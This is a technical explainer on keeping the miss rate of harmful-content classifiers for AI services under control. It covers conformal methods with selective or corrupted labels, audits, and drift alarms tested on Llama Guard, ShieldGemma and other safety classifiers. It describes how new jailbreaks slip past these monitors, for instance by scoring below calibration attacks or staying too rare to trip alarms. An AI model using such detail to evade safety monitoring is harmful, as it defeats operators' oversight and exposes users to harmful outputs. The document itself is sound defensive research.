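Either version is harder to apply to a harmful-content classifier than these tests suggest. The operator has to choose which requests to follow up before knowing which are harmful, and a random sample of ten or a hundred from two weeks' traffic of 14 million requests would almost always contain only benign ones. The method therefore needs an earlier step, such as user reports, to pick out likely harmful requests, and its guarantee then covers only the requests that this step finds.

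## When missed harms are never labelled

If reviewers see only the requests that the classifier blocks, nobody ever labels the harmful requests it misses. Labels collected this way are called selective, because the system's decisions determine which cases get one.

Selective labels push the adaptive rule steadily in the wrong direction, because it records only catches. At 0.00005 per catch, the level in the running example climbs from 0.01 to 0.02 after 200 of them, which takes about two days. The threshold is then the twentieth lowest calibration score instead of the tenth, and if the calibration attacks are representative, the miss rate has doubled. As more attacks get through, fewer catches remain to raise the level, so the climb slows down. After t days the level is roughly 1 − 0.99 × e^(−0.005t):

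| Day | Level and true miss rate | Harmful requests blocked a day | Miss rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99 | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 98 | 0% |
| 30 | 15% | 85 | 0% |
| 100 | 40% | 60 | 0% |
| 365 | 84% | 16 | 0% |

Over the year, about 19,900 of the 36,500 harmful requests would get through. The operator would see fewer blocked attacks, fewer complaints about wrongly blocked requests and no recorded misses, just as it would if attacks had declined.

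Capping the level at the target of 0.01 stops this drift. But with no recorded misses to lower it, the level then stays at 0.01 permanently. The operator is again using a fixed threshold, which doesn't adjust to the new jailbreak.

Recalibrating on caught attacks causes a slower version of the same problem. Suppose that once a month the operator replaces the calibration set with recent catches and sets the threshold to miss 1% of them. All of these attacks scored at or above the old threshold, so the new threshold misses 1% of the 99% that the old one caught, and the true miss rate rises from 1% to 1.99%. After 12 updates it is 12.2%, even if attackers never change what they send.

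### Semi-bandit feedback

Some conformal methods work with partly missing labels. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) considers a system that learns the true label only when its prediction set contains it. Otherwise, the system learns only that the label wasn't in the set. The paper's main example is a search tool that shows a user several documents. The user either picks the right one or reports that it isn't there.

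They describe the same feedback loop as above, in which a method that ignores its misses forms too favourable an estimate of the scores, which leads to more misses. In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès's method fell short of its coverage target when it updated its estimate of the score distribution only after successes.

Their own algorithm avoids the loop by starting from full caution. Applied to harm scores, it works as follows:

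1. Start with a threshold so low that the service flags everything.
2. After each catch, record the request's score. After each miss, record the current threshold in place of the unknown score.
3. Estimate the share of harmful requests that score below each possible threshold, and add a safety margin of √(ln T / t), where t is the number of harmful requests so far and T is the total planned in advance.
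4. Raise the threshold to the highest value at which the estimate plus the margin is within the target. Never lower it.

The substitution in step 2 does not affect the result because the calculation uses only the number of requests below the final threshold, not their exact scores. With a probability of at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold never rises above its ideal value.

The proof assumes independent draws from one distribution. Since the threshold can only go up, the method couldn't respond to a new jailbreak. It would also be slow at a 1% target, because the service has to block everything until the margin falls to 0.01, which takes 10,000 × ln T harmful requests. That is at least 116,000 requests whatever T the operator chooses, or more than three years at 100 a day.

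*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) removes the assumption about the distribution and allows adaptive attackers. It treats each candidate threshold as one arm of a slot machine and uses an existing algorithm for choosing among arms whose payoffs an adversary controls. The long-run miss rate then exceeds the target by at most the regret per step plus a small extra term. Each reported miss also gives information about many thresholds, because every threshold less cautious than the one in use would have missed the same case.

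Neither method solves the operator's problem, because both assume that somebody reports every miss. In the search example, a missing label is evidence of failure, but when a classifier lets a request through, the lack of a label doesn't indicate a miss, since nearly all such requests are benign. Search users also have a reason to report a document they can't find, while someone whose jailbreak worked has a reason to keep quiet.

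### Choosing requests to label at random

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume that the system gets no feedback on its decisions. For each case, their method either makes a prediction or asks for the correct label, never both. It is meant for systems that pass some inputs to a human or a stronger model, such as safety monitors for language models.

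Their method, online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ), chooses among a fixed list of thresholds between 0 and 1. These differ from the harm-score threshold in the running example. At threshold m, the prediction set contains every label whose probability is within m of the most likely label's, so a threshold of 0 normally gives a single label and a threshold of 1 gives all of them. The method works as follows:

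1. With a small fixed probability ε, ask for the label and make no prediction.
2. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random, favouring those with higher estimated total rewards, and output its prediction set.
3. After a query, work out the reward R that each threshold would have earned. The reward is 0 if the set would have missed the true label and 1 − m(1 − β) if it would have contained it, where β is roughly the coverage that the operator wants.
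4. Add 1 − (1 − R)/ε to each threshold's estimated total after a query, and add 1 after a prediction.

The addition in step 4 looks odd, but it is right on average. A query happens with probability ε, so the expected addition is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − R)/ε) = R

Suppose ε is 5% and a threshold would have missed a harmful input. A query happens 1 time in 20 and changes the threshold's total by 1 − 20 = −19. The other 19 times, the total rises by 1. The average change is zero, which is the correct reward for a miss.

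Wang and Simeone apply this technique, inverse-probability weighting, to late labels. It works because cases are labelled at random, each with the same known probability. When reviewers look only at blocked requests, the other requests have no chance of being labelled, and weighting cannot correct for that.

The full set always contains the true label and always earns β, so the best fixed threshold earns at least β per case on average. If the method's total reward over T cases is at most N below that threshold's, its average reward is at least β − N/T. A miss earns nothing and no case earns more than 1, so coverage is at least as high as the average reward. Low regret therefore guarantees coverage here, unlike with the pinball loss, where a near miss adds almost no loss.

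Skalse and colleagues bound the expected regret by

ln K/η + εT + ηT/ε

where K is the number of thresholds and η controls how strongly the method favours the leading ones. The first term is the cost of not knowing the best threshold at the start. The second is the cost of queries, which earn no reward, and the third comes from noise in the estimates. Setting ε to T^(−1/3) and η to T^(−2/3) × √(ln K) gives the coverage guarantee:

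expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln K) + 1) / T^(1/3)

### Why the bound says little about rare harms

With 32 thresholds, the gap between β and the guaranteed coverage after T requests is 4.72/T^(1/3). Reducing it to one percentage point takes about 105 million requests, or 105 days of the example's traffic. Reviewers would label about 223,000 of these requests, of which only 22 would be harmful. The bound holds only on average over the method's random choices. A version that holds with 95% probability gives a gap of 2.7 percentage points.

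The larger problem is that this guarantee covers all traffic. One percentage point of 105 million requests is about 1.05 million errors, a hundred times the number of harmful requests in that period. Running the method only on harmful requests would give a guarantee about the miss rate, but nobody can identify those requests in advance, and 105 million of them would take nearly 2,900 years to arrive.

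A better algorithm of the same kind wouldn't help much. Skalse and colleagues prove that no method can make worst-case regret in their game grow more slowly than T^(2/3) unless β is 1, in which case outputting every label is already optimal. If labels can arrive up to n requests late, interleaving n copies of the method multiplies the gap by the cube root of n.

Skalse and colleagues also assume an oblivious attacker, who may know the classifier, the algorithm and the target but doesn't adapt to which requests get through. Real attackers see which requests get through and reuse them. The coverage bound may still hold against such attackers, because it needs only the comparison with the full set, whose reward is β whatever attackers send. The estimates also stay unbiased if attackers choose each request before its random draw. Skalse and colleagues don't claim this extension and leave adaptive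 attackers to future work.

### The test on safety prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts for language models. Some prompts are plainly worded, and others are adversarial versions that disguise what they ask for. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort each prompt into one of 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. The training set had 10,719 plain prompts and no adversarial ones.

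On a separate test set, the classifier's accuracy was 78.5% for plain prompts and 59.1% for adversarial ones. Overall accuracy was 69%, but average performance across classes was much worse. The macro-F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights every class equally, was only 0.39.

They then ran OCPQ on 8,584 other plain prompts and 6,404 other adversarial prompts, with labels for about 5% of each. Coverage stayed above the theoretical bound, although the bound was easy to exceed with so few prompts. With 64 thresholds and β set to 0.75, coverage in the adversarial run was about 72%, compared with the guaranteed 48%, and the prediction sets contained an average of three of the 14 labels. With only eight thresholds, coverage rose to 78%, but the average set grew to almost six labels.

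Gibbs and Candès's method, which used every label, produced smaller sets at similar coverage. Skalse and colleagues call the gap surprisingly small given how much less information OCPQ used. The result suggests that a small random sample can replace complete labels when the classes are reasonably common.

The prompt test is weaker evidence about new jailbreaks. The plain and adversarial prompts ran as separate streams in random order, so the kind of attack never changed during a run. The researchers did test a sudden change with images, where OCPQ's coverage was affected but soon recovered. Coverage in the prompt test also counted safe prompts, so it doesn't give the miss rate for harmful ones. The dataset also wasn't built to imitate traffic in which one request in 10,000 is harmful.

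### What a 1% audit finds

An operator can use random sampling without OCPQ by letting requests through as usual and sending a random share of the unflagged ones to reviewers afterwards. At an audit rate of 1%, reviewers label about 10,000 requests a day, which takes 83 hours of work if each request takes 30 seconds.

Before the new technique arrives, the classifier misses one harmful request a day. The audit's reviewers see only one in a hundred of these misses, so they find one every 100 days on average. After the technique arrives, the classifier misses 3.95 a day, and the reviewers find one about every 25 days. In both cases, about 100 harmful requests get through for each one the reviewers find.

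Finding a single miss is also weak evidence of a change. Over 30 days, the audit has a 69% chance of finding at least one miss if the new technique is in use and a 26% chance if it isn't. But each miss it finds is an example of an attack that works, which the operator can study and use to search the logs for similar requests.

The adaptive rule could also use the audit's finds, counting each one 100 times to stand in for the misses that nobody saw. At a step size of 0.005, one find would lower the level by 0.495, and the service would then block everything for months, until it had caught thousands more attacks. A step size of 0.00005 avoids this, because a find then lowers the level by 0.00495, the same as an ordinary miss in the original rule. But the rule then responds very slowly. If the new technique's misses score below all the calibration attacks, the level takes about ten weeks on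 average to fall far enough to block everything, and by then the service has missed about 180 more harmful requests than the target allows.

### Sampling by score

Most unflagged requests are obviously harmless, so labelling them all at the same rate seems wasteful. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, let the chance of a label depend on the request, but never fall below a fixed minimum. As in OCPQ, they weight each observed loss by 1/q, where q is the probability that the request would be labelled. They give safety classifiers for language models as one possible use.

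Suppose the operator takes the 1% of unflagged requests that score closest to the threshold, labels half of them, and labels only 0.5% of the rest. This needs about as many labels as the uniform 1% audit. The table shows how often each audit would find one of the new technique's three misses a day:

| Where the misses score | Uniform audit | Weighted audit |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | Once every 33 days | Three times every two days |
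| Far below the threshold | Once every 33 days | Once every 67 days |

The weighted audit is about 50 times as fast when the classifier was nearly right and half as fast when it was confidently wrong. Biswas found such confident mistakes in prompt-injection detectors. An attacker who knows about the weighting can also aim for very low scores. In a related result, Skalse and colleagues prove that varying OCPQ's query rate according to past results and the current input can't improve on a fixed rate in the worst case.

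Xu and colleagues turn the weighted labels into a guarantee by means of imaginary bets:

1. Give every candidate threshold a stake of 1.
2. After each request, multiply the stake by 1 + bet × (tolerated loss − weighted loss). The weighted loss is zero if nobody labels the request.
3. Adopt a threshold only when its stake and those of all more cautious thresholds have reached 20.

If a threshold's true average loss is at or above the tolerated amount, its stake can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This bound is "anytime-valid", meaning it covers all times at once. The operator can therefore check the stakes after every request and loosen the threshold as soon as the evidence allows, with a 95% probability of never using an unsafe threshold.

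This is also slow when harms are rare. In the running example, one request in 10,000 is harmful and 1% of those may be missed, so the tolerated loss is one missed harmful request per million. The bet can't be much larger than the minimum labelling probability, q, or the stake could go negative. Even if reviewers never find a miss, each request multiplies the stake by at most about 1 + q/1,000,000, so the stake needs at least about 3,000,000/q requests to reach 20.

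If reviewers label everything, this takes three days of traffic, which contain 300 harmful requests, almost the same as the 299 that the fixed threshold needs for 95% confidence. If the minimum labelling rate is 1%, it takes 300 days, and with the 0.5% minimum in the weighted audit it takes 600. At the largest bet, finding a single miss among the requests labelled at the minimum rate would lose the entire stake, so in practice the bets have to be smaller and the wait is longer.

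*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces the bets with an explicit safety margin that also holds at all times. At a 1% target and 95% confidence, its formula requires blocking all requests until about 720 randomly chosen harmful ones have been collected. A 1% random sample of all traffic, blocked and unblocked, would contain one harmful request a day, so collecting 720 would take about two years.

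Both guarantees also assume independent draws from a stable distribution. Hultberg and colleagues allow the distribution to shift only if the operator knows how much more or less likely each kind of request has become, and nobody knows that about a new jailbreak. A threshold might accumulate favourable evidence over 300 quiet days and then remain in use while a new technique got through, because the old evidence would still count.

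### When the labels are wrong

Audits of rare events are very sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of benign requests harmful, a daily audit of 10,000 unflagged requests will produce ten false reports of missed harm, but find a real miss only once every 25 to 100 days. The adaptive rule would respond to the false reports by closing the service. A second reviewer could easily check the ten reports, but nobody would recheck the thousands of requests labelled benign, so any real miss the first reviewer overlooked would stay hidden.

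Mistakes about blocked requests have the opposite effect, making the adaptive rule too lenient. If reviewers wrongly confirm as harmful 1% of the roughly 10,000 benign requests blocked each day, they add 100 false catches to the 99 real ones. The rule allows one miss for every 100 confirmed harmful requests, so it would allow about two misses a day, double the target, while the recorded miss rate would still be 1%.

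Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse a simpler kind of error, in which a report turns a catch into a miss or a miss into a catch. The identity behind the adaptive rule still holds for the reported misses, so

true misses = reported misses + misses reported as catches − catches reported as misses

The two kinds of error cancel out when they occur in equal numbers. Wang and colleagues show that the gap between the true miss rate and the target is at most the sum of three terms: the usual long-run bound, the difference between the two error counts divided by T, and a term for how far wrong reports can push the threshold outside its normal range.

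At a 1% target, the errors are unlikely to cancel out, because there are about 99 catches for every miss. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, catches wrongly reported as misses use up the whole target, and the rule can meet it only by letting nothing harmful through. When Wang and colleagues tested random errors on images with a 10% target, the standard method became more cautious as the error rate rose.

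They offer two remedies. The simpler one treats any miss reported while the service is blocking everything as a catch, because the service can't miss a harmful request then. This stops false reports from pushing the level ever lower, but it doesn't correct errors made while the service is operating normally. Misses must also be reported quickly, because a miss reported today may have happened before the service began blocking everything.

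The other remedy measures the error rate. At chosen times, the method outputs either every label or no labels, so the true outcome is certain and can be compared with the report. The results are used to correct later updates. In the image test, both remedies brought coverage close to the target with smaller prediction sets. For a harmful-content classifier, however, outputting no labels would mean deliberately letting harmful requests through. An operator could instead measure reviewers' mistakes by mixing examples with known labels into their queue, which exposes no one to harm.

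Deliberately false reports are harder to deal with. Users may be the cheapest source of information about missed harms, but in the running example two unverified reports of misses are enough to close the service. Wang and colleagues bound the effect of arbitrary errors only in terms of how often the reports switch between right and wrong within a given period. With the standard and filtered methods, the resulting error may not shrink, however long the system runs. With compensation, it can become small, but only if the switches are rare, and an attacker has no reason to keep them rare.

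### Doing without harmful labels

*OSCS*, a paper by Hu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a method intended to control missed attacks without any labelled examples of them. The method estimates the distribution of an existing detector's scores in live traffic and updates the estimate as requests arrive. It uses this distribution to estimate each request's local false discovery rate, which here means the probability that accepting a request with that score would let a malicious one through.

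According to the abstract of *OSCS*, the method keeps the false acceptance rate at a chosen level, apart from an excess that vanishes under mild conditions, and did so in tests on jailbreaks and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model during training). The method is attractive to operators because it needs neither reviewers nor reported misses.

A rule based on the local false discovery rate naturally limits the share of accepted requests that are malicious, which is different from the share of malicious requests that the system accepts. In the running example, only 0.01% of requests are malicious, so a service that accepted everything would meet a 1% limit on the first share while missing every attack.

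Rare attacks also barely change the density estimate. Suppose the new technique's three misses a day all fall within a narrow band of scores that contains 1% of unflagged traffic. That band would also contain about 9,900 benign requests a day, and that number varies by about 100 from day to day. A change in what ordinary users ask for could easily affect the distribution more than the attack does.

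*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) states that calibrating a detector to control false positives on safe prompts doesn't by itself bound the share of unsafe prompts it misses. The paper's procedure uses m independent safe prompts and a target false positive rate of q. The true false positive rate is then at most q + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 safe prompts, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2.4%.

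## Drift alarms on four safety classifiers

An operator without labels can still monitor the classifier's scores. If recent scores stop resembling those from launch, the traffic has changed, and an alarm can prompt reviewers to investigate. In a preprint that first appeared in June 2026, Leong tested such alarms on four safety classifiers. These alarms detect changes in the scores, which may or may not mean that the classifier is missing more attacks.

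### Comparing recent scores with old ones

Leong's main alarm uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are:

1. Save the first w scores as a reference. In these experiments w was 100 or 200.
2. Keep a window of the latest w scores, dropping the oldest as each new one arrives.
3. For every possible cut-off, find the share of reference scores at or below it and the share of window scores at or below it. Take the largest gap between the two shares.
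4. Raise an alarm when this gap exceeds a set limit.

For example, if 99% of the reference scores are 0.1 or lower but only 69% of the window scores are, the gap is at least 0.30.

The gap is never exactly zero, even in unchanging traffic, so the limit has to allow for random variation. Leong ran the test on 50 streams of benign prompts, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. This should produce a false alarm in about 3% of benign streams. This estimate is rough because it depends on the few largest of the 50 values.

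If a share s of the window comes from a new source and the rest is unchanged, the gap is at most s, apart from chance variation. In one experiment, the alarm went off when the gap exceeded 0.292 with 100 reference scores, or 0.187 with 500. A new source would therefore typically have to supply at least about 29% of the window to set off the alarm with 100 reference scores, and about 19% with 500.

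### Five sudden shifts

Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models with 86 million parameters that Leong fine-tuned on WildGuardMix. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which the study used as released. Each run began with 500 benign prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of one of these kinds:

- **Paraphrase:** harmful prompts that GPT-4o had reworded.
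- **Code-switch:** prompts in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore.
- **Compositional:** harmful passages inside long, otherwise harmless text.
- **Temporal:** jailbreaks from public collections. Despite the name, the study didn't put them in order of date.
- **Adversarial suffix:** harmful prompts with machine-generated text at the end.

Four classifiers, five shifts, two window sizes and 20 random seeds make 800 runs. Each run had a control, a separate stream of 500 benign prompts. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm went off after the shift and did not go off on the control.

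By this measure, the test detected the shift in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. In the other 106, the alarm went off before the shift or on the control. It went off at some point in every shifted stream, so all the failures were false alarms. The table shows how many shifted prompts arrived, on average, before the alarm in the successful runs:

| Classifier | Paraphrase | Code-switch | Compositional | Temporal | Adversarial suffix | False alarms on controls |
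|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

Drift alarms took two to three times as long on Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as on the small models for paraphrased and Singlish prompts, but not for adversarial suffixes. The delay measured on one classifier therefore doesn't reliably predict the delay on another. Alarms came slightly sooner with the shorter window, after an average of 39.7 prompts compared with 45.6 for the longer one.

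These delays were measured on a much larger change than a new jailbreak would cause. The reference prompts were all benign, and after the switch most prompts were harmful. In the running example, this would be like the harmful share of traffic jumping from 0.01% to nearly 100%. Leong acknowledges that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

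A classifier that works well gives harmful prompts much higher scores than benign ones, and this gap sets off the alarm quickly. Attacks that made harmful prompts score as safe mostly raised no alarm on the classifier they fooled.

Some of the shifted data also had faults. The software cut every prompt off after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 compositional prompts, but the alarm still went off. In the samples Leong checked by hand, at least 14% of the paraphrases and 20% of the Singlish prompts were refusals from the model that should have rewritten the original prompts.

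These percentages would also mean many false alarms in practice, because each is for a stream of 500 prompts, and the service in the running example receives that many every 43 seconds. A rate of 2% per stream would mean about 40 false alarms a day, and 9.5% about 190. The operator would need a much higher limit, which would make the test slower and less sensitive. Even the measured percentages may be too low, because the prompts in every control also formed one of the 50 streams used to set the limit.

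The study has a single author, and the current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one. Two of them fixed errors in the detection code. Leong repeated all 800 runs with the corrected test, and the number of detections changed only from 693 to 694, so the main result looks stable. Other claims turned out to be wrong. For example, an earlier version reported that a betting test detected small changes better than the window test, but it had given the betting test 500 reference scores and the window test only 100. When both tests had the same number of reference scores, the window test detected as many of the changes and was faster.

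### Betting that the scores have changed

A conformal test martingale uses bets in place of a window, much like the method that Xu and colleagues use to certify thresholds. In Leong's version:

1. Compare each new score with 500 benign reference scores and calculate a p-value, p. This is roughly twice the share of reference scores that are at least as extreme in the same direction, so an unusually high or low score gives a small p.
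2. Multiply a stake, which starts at 1, by 0.3 × p^(−0.7).
3. Start another stake with each new prompt, and keep only the latest 50.
4. Raise an alarm when any stake reaches 1,000.

If the scores haven't changed, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The multiplier then averages 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. A p-value above about 0.18 shrinks the stake. The smallest possible p-value, 2/501, multiplies it by about 14, so three of the most extreme scores in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

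By Ville's inequality, a single stake has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 without a real change, so 50 stakes together have at most a 5% chance. This doesn't bound the false alarm rate over a long period, because every prompt after the first 50 starts another stake. The argument also requires each bet to be fair given all the earlier ones, which Leong doesn't prove for a test that reuses the same 500 reference scores.

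The martingale raised false alarms in at most 1% of benign streams for every classifier, without a separately tuned limit for each. But Leong created those streams by drawing repeatedly from the same 500 reference scores, so they don't show how the test would behave on new benign prompts.

The martingale has a lower false alarm rate but misses some shifts. It detected every shift for the two small models but only 57% to 77% for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose benign scores vary more. It is also less reliable when only some of the traffic changes. An ordinary benign prompt typically shrinks the stake by about 40%, so roughly one prompt in six must have the most extreme score possible for the stake to keep growing. Leong tested this on Llama Guard by gradually mixing shifted prompts into benign traffic. When the final share of shifted prompts was 20%, the martingale detected the change in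 13% of runs and the window test in 97%.

### Adding up small changes

The window test is limited by the share of scores that change, however extreme they are. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, also takes into account how far each score is from normal. In its standard form, it expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above the reference average, then updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + standardised score − k]

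An alarm goes off when the total exceeds a set limit. Subtracting the constant k, which Leong set to 0.5, from each score keeps chance variation from building up. An average benign prompt therefore lowers the total by 0.5. A prompt ten standard deviations above average adds 9.5, which 19 average prompts would cancel out. If more high scores arrive before then, the total keeps climbing.

Leong compared the tests in a simulation where attacks made up a constant share of traffic:

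| Test | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of runs | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window test | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |

At a 12% share, the window test detected the attack in 55% of runs, while CUSUM detected it in all runs. The lowest share tested was 4%, so CUSUM might detect smaller shares.

The simulation favoured all the tests. Leong drew the attack scores from a bell curve based on DeBERTa's scores for paraphrased prompts, and started every test at the moment the attack began. He ran only 20 attacks for each share, all on one classifier. The result is a reason to try CUSUM on real traffic, but the 4% figure may not hold there.

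### When benign traffic changes

Changes in what ordinary users ask for can also set off these alarms. Leong combined benign prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and conversations with several messages, and scored them with DeBERTa. The window test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit using a sample of the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

This helps only if the sample stays representative. If users start asking for more fiction a month later, the operator has to set the limit again, and the new reference sample could include prompts from an attack already under way. The experiment may also understate the problem, because Leong removed every prompt that scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts.

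CUSUM's false alarm rate reached 100% in one run of the mixed-traffic experiment, but rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of what should have been the same experiment. Leong hasn't explained the difference and doesn't claim that CUSUM is robust to mixed traffic.

Benign drift also affects the classifier's own threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign prompts flagged a larger share of those from real users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's representations in a language model's layers with those of known benign and malicious prompts. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the real users' benign prompts, depending on the language model. Chance variation in a calibration set of 200 would rarely push the rate above about 9%.

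Correcting the false positive rate raised the miss rate. On Llama-2, one of the four language models, MTK detected an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve jailbreak families with the original threshold and 57.0% after the researchers recalibrated the threshold on real-user prompts. A small change in the threshold could also greatly change the detection rate for a single family. For one family on Llama-2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

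If an operator instead sets the threshold from harmful examples, benign drift doesn't affect the miss rate but changes how many benign requests the service blocks. If the false positive rate in the running example grew by the same factors as MTK's, from 1% to between 2.3% and 5.4%, the service would block 23,000 to 54,000 benign requests a day. Raising the threshold to prevent this would push the miss rate above its target.

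### Reweighting the calibration set after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator has to decide what to do about the threshold. If the new requests resemble some calibration examples more than others, those examples could count for more. Leong tested a method that does this without new labels:

1. Collect embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each prompt inside the classifier, for the calibration prompts and for recent prompts.
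2. Train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to tell the two groups apart.
3. Use its output to estimate a density ratio for each calibration prompt, meaning how common prompts like it are in recent traffic compared with the calibration data. This ratio is the prompt's weight.
4. Limit the weights to between 0.1 and 10 so that no single prompt dominates.
5. Recompute the conformal cut-off with the weighted calibration scores.

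Suppose half the calibration attacks use role-play and half use translation, but nearly all recent attacks use role-play. Accurate density ratios would give almost all the weight to the role-play examples, so the cut-off would suit the recent attacks.

For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, every calibration prompt received the minimum weight of 0.1. Their embeddings have 768, 4,096 and 3,584 dimensions, but the logistic regression had only a few hundred prompts to train on. It therefore separated calibration prompts from recent traffic perfectly and classified every calibration prompt as unlike recent traffic. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the method did almost nothing, and it gave no warning that it had failed.

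One sign of the failure is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of calibration prompts, here 300, when all the weights are the same. For these three classifiers, it was 300 on all three shifts Leong tested. A high value normally means an estimate makes good use of its data, so an operator could easily mistake this result for success.

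A control experiment supports the explanation for Text-Moderation. Leong randomly split embeddings of ordinary benign prompts into two groups, so there was no real difference between them. The logistic regression still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did little better than guessing on new data. Leong didn't run this control on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This stopped the collapse for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on the temporal shift, and coverage recovered:

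| Classifier | Coverage after the shift, full embeddings | Coverage after the shift, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.5% | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 89.5% |

The target was 90%. The choice of 32 dimensions matters because ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 and both classifiers' weights collapsed at 128. Leong didn't measure the recovery in coverage on the other shifts.

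DeBERTa's embeddings have as many dimensions as Text-Moderation's, but its weights didn't collapse even with full embeddings. Reweighting raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased prompts, but by only two percentage points on adversarial suffixes.

None of these figures shows that reweighting keeps a miss-rate target. The calibration prompts were all benign and the shifted prompts all harmful, so the method set a cut-off for harmful prompts using weighted benign ones. The study also didn't measure how many labels the prediction sets contained. A method can reach high coverage by labelling most prompts "benign or harmful", which doesn't help a service that has to decide whether to block them.

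In the running example, reweighting also can't catch attacks that score below all 999 calibration attacks unless it blocks everything, because the weighted threshold is still one of those 999 scores.

### Two flagged requests in 1,100

The new jailbreak accounts for 5 of the service's 1,000,000 requests a day, so it would change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap in a window of all traffic by about 0.000005 at most. The limits in Leong's experiments were tens of thousands of times larger.

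Monitoring only flagged requests removes most of the benign traffic. Suppose the classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the earlier calculations. It then flags about 1,100 requests a day, of which 1,000 are benign and 96 are harmful. Only two of the flagged requests use the new technique. The classifier misses three others that use it, so this monitoring excludes them.

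The technique's share of flagged requests is therefore about 0.2%, far below the 4% that CUSUM detected in simulation. To reach 4%, attackers would have to use the technique about 114 times a day, and about 68 of those requests would get through. Reaching the 20% that the window test needed would take about 680 uses a day, of which about 410 would get through. These figures are optimistic because flagged requests all score above the threshold, so the technique's scores would stand out less among them than harmful scores do among benign ones.

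The operator could go further by having reviewers check all 1,100 flagged requests and monitoring only the 96 confirmed harmful ones. The technique's share would be about 2%, rising to 4% if its use doubled to ten requests a day. At the simulated delay of 931 requests, CUSUM would then take nine or ten days to raise an alarm, and nearly 60 attacks would get through in that time. The alarm would still be useful if the operator would otherwise never find out. But it would work only if the new technique's caught requests scored differently from familiar ones, which the example doesn't guarantee.

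A test on embeddings could in principle detect attacks whose scores look normal. Leong tried maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of prompts within and between two groups. It detected all 120 shifts in a smaller experiment, with false alarm rates between 0% and 10% depending on the classifier. Every window tested after the shift contained only shifted prompts, so the result is little evidence that the test would detect a technique that is rare in traffic. A different approach is to check whether each request comes from an unfamiliar attack source, which doesn't require the technique to be common.

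### Tracking the miss rate itself

With labels, an operator can test directly whether the miss rate has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore changes that don't hurt performance. Their method applies to any bounded loss:

1. Before launch, use labelled examples to calculate an upper bound on the model's average loss.
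2. After launch, update a lower bound on the average loss as labels arrive. This bound has to hold at all times at once, with high probability.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance that the operator has chosen.

Each of the two bounds can fail with a small probability. If these probabilities add up to 5%, the chance of ever raising an alarm without a harmful change is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. The operator can replace the first bound with a fixed limit, such as a 1% miss rate. The method still works when labels arrive late or in batches, and one version allows the distribution to keep changing as long as the cases are independent.

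In the running example, a simple test of this kind tracks a betting stake that starts at 1. It multiplies the stake by 3.95 after each miss and by 0.97 after each catch, and raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. At a 1% miss rate, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising an alarm to 5%. If the new jailbreak raises the miss rate to 3.95%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 120 confirmed harmful requests, which takes a little over a day.

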